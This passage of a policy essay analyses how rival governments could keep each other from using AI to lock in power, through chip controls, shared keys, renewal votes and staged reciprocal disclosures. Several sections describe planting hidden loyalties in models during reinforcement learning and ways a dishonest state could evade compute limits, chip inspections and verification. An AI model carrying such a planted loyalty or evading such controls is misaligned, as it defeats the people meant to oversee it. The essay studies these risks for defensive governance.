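Leaving might still be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of agreements between two blocs that can be applied to the project. Each bloc scores 1 while both cooperate. If one leaves, a race begins, and the winner scores W while the loser scores nothing. With probability q the race ends in a catastrophe and both score nothing. If the first to leave has a chance s of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, it does better to stay as long as

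W × (1 − q) × s < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest values of 1.5 for W and 10% for q. With those values, a bloc will stay unless its chance of winning is above 74%. If W is 2, the threshold falls to 56%. A government that wanted its values to rule forever might put W at 10, and it would then leave if its chance of winning were above 11%. A joint project could raise that chance, because the departing country's staff would know how to build the latest model and might take a copy with them.

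A milder arrangement would share only the finished models. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could install a model on sealed chips in another country. The recipient could use the model in private but could not copy or alter it, and the developer could not withdraw it. This would narrow the gap between a leader and its rivals. But if the rivals feared that the model had a hidden loyalty, they would be installing it in their own institutions without being able to inspect it.

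Two governments that share control of training infrastructure can also create a lock-in together. If the rivals hold four of the five keys and any four are enough to proceed, they need nobody else's approval and could agree to divide the world between them permanently. Requiring all five keys would give the neutral party a veto, but would also let it stop the project whenever it wished. Countries without keys would still have no say, and those that fear a permanent partnership between the two strongest powers might prefer them to remain rivals.

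### How little computing a lock-in might need

Limits on computing are easiest to enforce when a dangerous model takes an enormous training run. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given level of ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers.

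Suppose a hidden project has ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. It would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If better algorithms cut the required operations by two thirds every year, then two years later the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 32 days. A fixed limit would therefore permit more capable models each year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

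*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing. One reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may have used more computing, and that the amount the dangerous abilities require is what matters. This correction is fair for 2026, but further progress in algorithms would weaken it.

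Some researchers would limit a measure of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. A developer could plant a loyalty in the model at this later stage without changing the measured loss.

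The small runs that inspectors would struggle to detect would also fall far below any practical limit on computing. At the assumed rate, a hundred chips running for a day perform about 1/29,000 of 10^26 operations. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a way to limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable, and treat activities that use little computing as negligible. This exception is sensible for their purpose of slowing progress, but a rule against lock-in could not include it.

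Small runs also make cheating on the hardware easier. Aarne and Petrie note that a state would have to compromise many chips to train a forbidden frontier model, but only a few to retrain an existing one in a forbidden way. Extracting a model from the controlled system might take only one. Among other checks on manufacturing, they suggest examining one finished device in a thousand. If a factory had sabotaged 1,000 devices, examiners would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100 sabotaged devices, the chance would be just under 10%, and with ten it would be 1%.

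A government could also, without any sabotage, use chips made before the rules took effect and keep them in a data center that inspectors might never find. Aarne and Petrie propose registering existing powerful chips, and think the rules could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. That exemption is reasonable if the aim is to govern the most powerful models. Losing track of a hundred registered chips would matter little for that aim, but could matter a great deal if someone used them to retrain the model that commands an army.

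Even so, controls that cannot reliably prevent lock-in might prevent a locked-in state from dominating others, as long as dominance required large amounts of computing. Suppose there is an even chance that A wants both lock-in and dominance, and that the controls would stop one in five attempts at lock-in but four in five attempts at dominance. B would then face a 40% chance of living beside a permanently fixed regime, but only a 10% chance of being dominated by it. Whether B could accept this depends on how much it fears the regime's existence and how much it fears being dominated. The controls would not protect the people living under the regime.

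### When a guarantee becomes a lock-in

The more securely two governments bind themselves to shared control of training infrastructure, the closer they come to creating the lock-in they are trying to prevent. If they gave each other a permanent veto over large training runs in 2034, people in 2080 would still live under that division of power, even if one of the two countries had become a tyranny or a third had outgrown them both.

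A good reason to prefer a rule against entrenchment to a permanent constitution is that the rule forbids only the removal of future options. But chips cannot enforce that rule directly. They can limit operations and require signatures, and restrictions that serve the purpose well in 2034 may serve it badly by 2080. Making these restrictions permanent would also keep the original keyholders in power indefinitely.

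The usual way to keep such restrictions from being permanent is to set an expiry date. Its effect depends on what the chips do when the rules expire. If the restrictions end, an aggressive state can wait for the date. A five-year guarantee would reassure B only if B expected the danger to pass within five years or could use the time to catch up.

If the chips stop working instead, an aggressive state gains nothing by waiting. But then any government whose signature is needed for renewal can threaten to shut everything down. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be especially dangerous if one government had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, since its refusal to sign would disable only the other governments' chips.

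A third possibility is for the chips to fall back on basic permissions, which might allow small computations and models that the keyholders had already approved, but no frontier research. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, though they think early FlexHEGs could probably not support it. This fallback would make expiry much less frightening. But the small computations could include a run that planted a loyalty, and if approvals were irrevocable, a disloyal model that the examiners had missed would have permission to run forever.

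Renewal votes let each generation decide whether to keep the rules. Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every major party to sign a change, but lets a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. With the five keys, a change might need four signatures and an extension three. If one rival refused to sign an extension, the other rival and the neutral party could still keep the system running, but they could also extend the rules indefinitely against its wishes. Requiring four signatures for an extension would let either rival block it, and so threaten to shut the system down unless the others made concessions.

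Frequent votes also give an agreement more opportunities to collapse. If each renewal independently has a 2% chance of failing, quarterly renewals have a 33% chance of failing at least once in five years, compared with 10% for annual renewals. Suppose again that B sees an even chance that A is planning a lock-in, and that any failed vote would end the restrictions and leave A free to complete it. Quarterly votes alone would expose B to a lock-in risk of about 17%, more than the 10% it can accept, while annual votes would expose it to about 5%. With annual votes, however, people who wanted to change a bad rule might have to wait a year.

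Amendable rules have a different weakness. B's veto over amendments protects B only while B is willing to use it. If AI made A far stronger, A could threaten or bribe B into approving amendments that remove the restrictions, and the power shift problem would return.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. This answers part of the objection, because nobody could use it to tighten control over future generations. But governments could not add a restriction if they discovered a new way to plant loyalties. They would have to start with very strict rules and relax them as they learned what was safe, which would delay useful work and might be unacceptable except after a serious accident. Another idea is to limit what future rules may require or allow, for example by banning rules that favor one country. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone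 could state such a principle precisely enough for a chip to apply it.

A more promising compromise is to make leaving slow and visible but still possible. Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, a state with its own chip industry could gradually withdraw by making unrestricted chips again, which would give the others a chance to react. An agreement could build on this by letting any party leave after a fixed period of notice, during which its existing chips would remain subject to the rules. If B needed two years to prepare its defenses, three years' notice would protect it. With that notice period, people in 2080 who wanted to end an arrangement made in 2034 could do so by 2083.

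This would reduce credibility somewhat, because B would receive a warning instead of a permanent guarantee. The warning would be of little use if A had become so strong that B could not defend itself however much notice it had. A could also begin preparing in secret long before giving notice. A longer notice period would give B more protection, but a fifty-year period would keep most adults who wanted to leave bound for the rest of their lives.

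## Whether trust can grow through small reciprocal steps

Shared control would require two governments to sign a large agreement before they trusted each other. With staged reciprocity, one government could instead take a small step and go further only if the other matches it. Neither risks much at once, and each step gives both some evidence about whether to take the next.

### Osgood's plan

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known version in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), as a way to slow the nuclear arms race. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

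A government following GRIT first announces a deliberate policy of reducing tension. It then names a step and a date, invites its rival to respond however it chooses, and takes the step on that date whether or not the rival has promised anything. The rival must be able to check each step easily. No step may weaken the government's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack or resist a conventional one. The steps should be spread over different regions and kinds of policy so that the risks are not concentrated in one area. If the rival responds, the government takes larger steps. If the rival does nothing, the government takes several more small steps before giving up. If the rival exploits a step, the government pushes back just enough to restore the earlier position.

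Osgood wanted to overcome the habit of explaining away an enemy's good behavior. In May 1956, when the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. A single gesture like this is easy to dismiss, but Osgood hoped that a long series would be harder to dismiss if the government making the gestures announced each one beforehand and kept to its schedule.

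GRIT differs from tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, although people often confuse the two. Tit-for-tat won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the second against more than sixty other entries. But two tit-for-tat players who are already punishing each other will keep doing so forever, which is roughly the situation GRIT is meant to end. A side using GRIT also varies the size of its moves and continues despite some silence from the other side.

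This tolerance matters when the two sides can misread each other. Suppose 5% of honest steps look like cheating. If each government takes ten steps, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty looks like a breach. Under strict tit-for-tat, one government would punish the supposed breach, the other would retaliate, and the cycle could continue indefinitely. A more patient government would let the first incident pass, but a faker could then cheat once and call it a misunderstanding.

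### Why small steps make betrayal less tempting

Small steps limit what either side can gain by betraying the other. Suppose that a government which betrays its partner gains 10 more in that round than it would by cooperating, but loses all later cooperation, worth 4 a round. Let p be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. The lost cooperation is then worth 4p + 4p² + 4p³ and so on, which adds up to 4p / (1 − p). The government does better to cooperate if

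4p / (1 − p) ≥ 10

so p must be at least 10/14, or about 71%. Now suppose that both governments expose everything at once, and betrayal gains 100. The threshold rises to 100/104, or about 96%. In the first case a government has to expect at least two and a half more rounds, and in the second it has to expect 25.

The comparison assumes that cooperation is worth 4 a round no matter how much is exposed. If exposing everything also made cooperation ten times as valuable, the threshold would fall back to 71%. Small steps are therefore most useful when greater exposure adds more danger than benefit. For example, a complete list of a country's data centers and their defenses might help a saboteur far more than it would help an inspector.

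How often the two sides take steps also matters, but more frequent steps help only if each one is smaller. Suppose that each year there is a 40% chance that one side's AI pulls so far ahead that it stops cooperating. With one round a year, p is 60%, which is below the 71% threshold, so cooperation fails. With a round every three months, p rises to 88%, but each round of cooperation is worth only 1. If betrayal still gains 10, the threshold rises to 91% and cooperation still fails. If each quarterly step exposes only a quarter as much, so that betrayal gains 2.5, the threshold returns to 71% and cooperation holds.

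### When someone knows which step is the last

These calculations assume that nobody knows when the sequence will end. If two governments agree on exactly ten disclosures, neither has any future cooperation to lose at the tenth, so each does better by cheating. Since both can foresee this, they have no future cooperation to lose at the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier disclosure.

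Real people rarely follow this logic to its conclusion. In 1982 David Kreps and three colleagues showed why even calculating players might not follow it. If each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, each does better by imitating such a player until shortly before the end. In Pedro Dal Bó's experiments, reported in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), players cooperated about 9% of the time in single rounds, 27% when there was an even chance of another round, and 38% when the chance was three in four. Games with a three-in-four chance of continuing last four rounds on average, but players who knew there would be exactly four rounds cooperated less, especially in the final one.

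Kreps's explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because the imitators behave exactly as a faker would. With AI, the last step comes when one side no longer needs the other's cooperation, so this is partly the power shift problem again. But a faker may also know when that will happen while its rival does not. If it expects to complete its lock-in next autumn, it can match every disclosure until then. Its rival, seeing an unbroken record, would grow steadily more confident as the danger increased.

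### Steps too small to convince

The size of the first step is also hard to choose. In *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* (2006), the political scientist Evan Montgomery describes the same dilemma Yoder found, that gestures convincing enough to reassure a rival leave an honest state exposed, while safer ones are easy to copy. Montgomery thinks states can escape this dilemma only in rather special conditions, which depend on whether they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and which kind has the advantage. AI systems are unlikely to meet those conditions, since the same model can look for a network's weaknesses to repair them or to attack them.

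Suppose a disclosure is so easy that 95% of honest actors make it and 85% of fakers do. Each such disclosure multiplies the odds of honesty by only about 1.12. A rival that begins 80% confident that an actor is honest needs eight disclosures to reach 90% confidence and 29 to reach 99%. At one disclosure every three months, reaching 90% takes two years and reaching 99% takes more than seven. These estimates are too optimistic, because a faker that can make the first disclosure can probably make the next seven, so the later ones add little evidence.

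Osgood's remedy was to enlarge the steps as the rival responded. This fits Kydd's model, in which the stakes in the first round must be substantial but low enough for a wary state to accept. Opening steps with very little at stake therefore do little to distinguish honest states from dishonest ones. They mainly let officials meet, agree on terms and find out whether the other side does what it announces.

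### Osgood's plan in the laboratory

Pilisuk and Skolnick (1968) tested the plan in *Inducing Trust*, using a game that resembled disarmament. In each round, a player decided how many of five missiles to convert into factories. Factories paid best if both sides disarmed, but a player who kept more missiles than the other gained at the other's expense. Some people played against each other. Others unknowingly played against a program that kept either as many missiles as they had last shown or one fewer. In some versions, players also learned the program's planned move beforehand.

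People cooperated more with either program than with each other. The more generous program, which was closer to Osgood's plan, did best when it announced its moves honestly, but it had little advantage over simple matching.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold ran a longer series of experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, usually with students playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a simulated partner. After a competitive start, the partner would announce that it meant to cooperate, say what it would choose next, and then choose it. In a 1978 review, Lindskold found support for most parts of the plan. Announcing an intention increased cooperation if the partner then acted on it, and persisting for several rounds also helped. He later found that GRIT could win over even players who had started out competitive.

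Other experiments support the idea of starting small. In *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006), Andreoni and Samuelson had people play the prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner, keeping the total stakes fixed but varying how much of them came in each round. People did better when the first round had the smaller share.

However, the GRIT experiments did not test whether people can recognise an insincere initiator, which is the question that matters most for lock-in. The experimenters programmed the conciliatory partner to be honest, so the results show only that a sincere initiator can often win cooperation. Yoder and Haynes did include hostile players, and cooperation between benign players failed much more often than the theory predicted.

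### Kennedy's summer of 1963

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, and in October Kennedy approved a sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

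The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) and saw it as a real trial of ideas much like Osgood's. The order of events fits his reading, since each side made gestures before it had a binding promise from the other. But the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments only eight months earlier. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, which gave him a reason to improve relations with Washington. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so much of the work was already done.

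Kennedy also gave up little by making his pledge. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, could still test underground, and could detect Soviet atmospheric tests without entering the country. The case is good evidence that small steps can quickly lead to a deal that both sides already want and can verify for themselves. However, the parties cannot verify a promise not to lock in values in this way.

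### Gorbachev's moratorium and the joint experiment

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda and kept testing. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The moratorium largely failed as a signal to Washington, much as Montgomery's argument would predict for a gesture that a state could reverse at any time.

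It did, more usefully, make room for scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in the summer of 1986. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the two governments measured one nuclear explosion in Nevada and another in Kazakhstan, and scientists from each country brought their own instruments to the other's site. The governments wanted to know whether they could verify the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests in a treaty they had signed in 1974 but never ratified. They signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

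This is perhaps the best precedent for AI in this history, because the two sides tested a method together before either had to rely on it, and neither had to decide whether the other was honest. In an AI version, a hidden loyalty might be planted in a harmless model, and experts from both countries would try to find it.

Kydd credits the wider thaw mainly to larger concessions, such as the inspections of the INF Treaty and the cut of 500,000 troops that Gorbachev announced in December 1988. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, instead emphasize the failing Soviet economy, which would have pushed almost any Soviet leader toward retrenchment. If they are right, the concessions reassured Washington partly because its rival was getting weaker. A government that is rapidly getting stronger through AI cannot reassure its rivals in this way.

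### Argentina and Brazil

In the early 1980s, Argentina and Brazil both had military governments and nuclear programs that were not fully open to international inspection. Their cooperation began when Argentina privately told Brazil that it could enrich uranium, shortly before announcing it publicly in November 1983. Brazil returned the courtesy in 1987. After the two presidents issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy in November 1985, they began visiting each other's sensitive sites. President Sarney of Brazil toured Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and President Alfonsín of Argentina visited the Brazilian plant at Aramar the following April.

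In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to create ABACC, a joint agency through which each country's inspectors examine the other's nuclear facilities. An agreement signed that December added inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The arrangement is still in place, and of the three cases it comes closest to the standing, mutual access that rival AI powers would need.

But the visits may have been as much a result of trust as a cause of it. The two countries had settled a serious dispute over river dams in 1979, and civilian presidents had replaced the generals by 1985. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, argues that leaders who want to open their economies to trade and investment have good reasons to give up ambiguous nuclear programs, whatever their neighbors do. Former officials interviewed for *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea,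 Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) also remembered a milder rivalry than outsiders had assumed. Reciprocal steps seem to have built a durable institution between rivals whose hostility was already fading, which is a smaller achievement than making peace between enemies. The inspectors also had a physical material, uranium, to count, as inspectors in South Africa did.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

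The 2026 talks between the United States and China, which began with an agreement in May to hold a dialogue, are the nearest thing to a staged sequence on AI. Specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the first talks to cover basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

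On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The two countries held their first AI dialogue that month as part of a round of trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had hoped for an exchange among technical experts, well apart from trade talks.

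Before meeting President Xi in Washington on September 24, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Within two days, the governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what notice each side would have to give the other.

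The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, still called it AI. The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is an awkward start for an agreement that will depend on shared definitions.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. The clearest example of reciprocity in his speech was a new Board of Trade, which is to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Each side can see what it is giving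 and getting, and customs officers can check it, but the AI talks have no comparable unit of exchange.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear because, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of major operations. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically.

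BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader understanding but did not specify the guardrails. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. There may have been good reasons for the restrictions, but their timing went against Osgood's approach.

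Nothing the two governments have announced on AI would be hard for a faker to do, and neither government can verify any of it. A faking government can talk about test methods almost as easily as an honest one. The military understanding includes no inspections, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how it would work. Even a locked-in army could satisfy it. If machines selected only officers loyal to one ruler, and those officers approved every strike, a human would still be involved each time.

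The incident channel has more potential. A government that reported a dangerous failure its rival had not noticed would embarrass itself and might reveal a weakness, so the first such report would be the first informative step in the sequence. But the rival could not tell that a report had been withheld unless the incident came to light some other way. As of mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

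One can still defend the talks as preparation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency arises. That would be worthwhile even if neither side learned anything about the other's intentions. But larger steps are hard to arrange even between companies in the same country. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's models. The tests would have exposed few secrets, since the models were already available to anyone.

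### Diplomacy at the pace of AI

METR estimated in November 2026 that the time horizons of AI models on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The table compares past sequences with that rate of doubling.

| Sequence | Time taken | Doublings of AI time horizons in the same period |
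|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's speech to the signing of the test ban, 1963 | 8 weeks | 0.5 |
| Beijing summit to Shenzhen meeting, 2026 | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Gorbachev's moratorium to the end of the joint experiment, 1985–88 | 37 months | 10 |
| First Argentine-Brazilian declaration to the agreement on ABACC, 1985–91 | 68 months | 19 |

Time horizons would therefore have roughly tripled between the Beijing summit in May and the Shenzhen meeting in November. Ten doublings would multiply them by about a thousand. Nobody can safely extrapolate the trend that far, and a longer time horizon is not the same as more national power. Still, a sequence that took as long as Argentina and Brazil's would probably end under conditions its designers had not planned for, long after the models that the two sides examined in the first year had gone out of service.

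Kennedy's eight weeks followed five years of negotiation and research on detecting nuclear tests, so they are less of an exception than they look. Governments could do similar groundwork on AI before they are ready to trust each other. If engineers had already tried out the inspection equipment and lawyers had drafted the access rules, a political opening might produce an agreement in weeks. AI could also speed up some of the technical work, but it would help less with the politics, which probably caused most of the delay in South America.

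### An order for AI disclosures

A sequence for AI might begin with steps that a government can stop without having lost much, and leave until later the steps that permanently give something away. Access is usually reversible because a government can send inspectors home, but it can't take back what they have learned. One possible order follows, with both sides taking each step.

| Step | Cost to an honest government | What it could undo |
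|---|---|---|
| 1. Define reportable incidents and report a past one | Some embarrassment | Future reports |
| 2. Test each other's public models and exchange the results | Small | Future tests |
| 3. Publish who may change or replace the models that serve the security forces, with a fingerprint of each version | Moderate, since this reveals part of the command structure | Future updates, but not the published record |
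| 4. Let inspectors count chips and check logs at one data center | Larger, including the risk of sabotage | Access, but not knowledge of the site |
| 5. Let the rival choose logged versions for confidential examination | High | Access, but not what the examiners learn |
| 6. Retrain the security forces' models under joint supervision | Very high | Very little |

The governments would not have to take equal risks at every step. China's developers already publish many of their weights, so China would lose less from the second step than the United States would. A fair exchange might match an American disclosure about a closed model with a Chinese disclosure about a government system. Osgood's rule that the rival chooses its own response allows this, although each side would have to judge whether the response was big enough.

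A faker could easily complete the first two steps, and perhaps the third. It would start to look for excuses at the fourth or fifth, when inspectors might find what it was hiding. So would many honest governments, because armies dislike showing their systems to anyone. Suppose that 60% of honest governments and 20% of fakers would accept the fifth step. A rival that was 80% confident the government was honest would become 92% confident if it accepted and 67% confident if it refused. The rival would learn far more from either response than it could from another round of talks.

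Preparation for the fifth step has to begin before the governments reach it, because examiners can choose among past versions of a model only if the government has kept them, and a log written afterwards will convince nobody. Each government could start recording fingerprints of its models now and deposit them, sealed, with a third party. This would reveal nothing and cost little, and either government could stop at any time. If the two sides reached the fifth step in 2029, they would have three years of records to examine.

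They should also not stop at the sixth step. If everyone knew disclosure would end once the models had been retrained, a faker would need to behave only until then. The fourth and fifth steps could continue indefinitely, with inspectors choosing the dates at random, so no government would know which visit would be the last.
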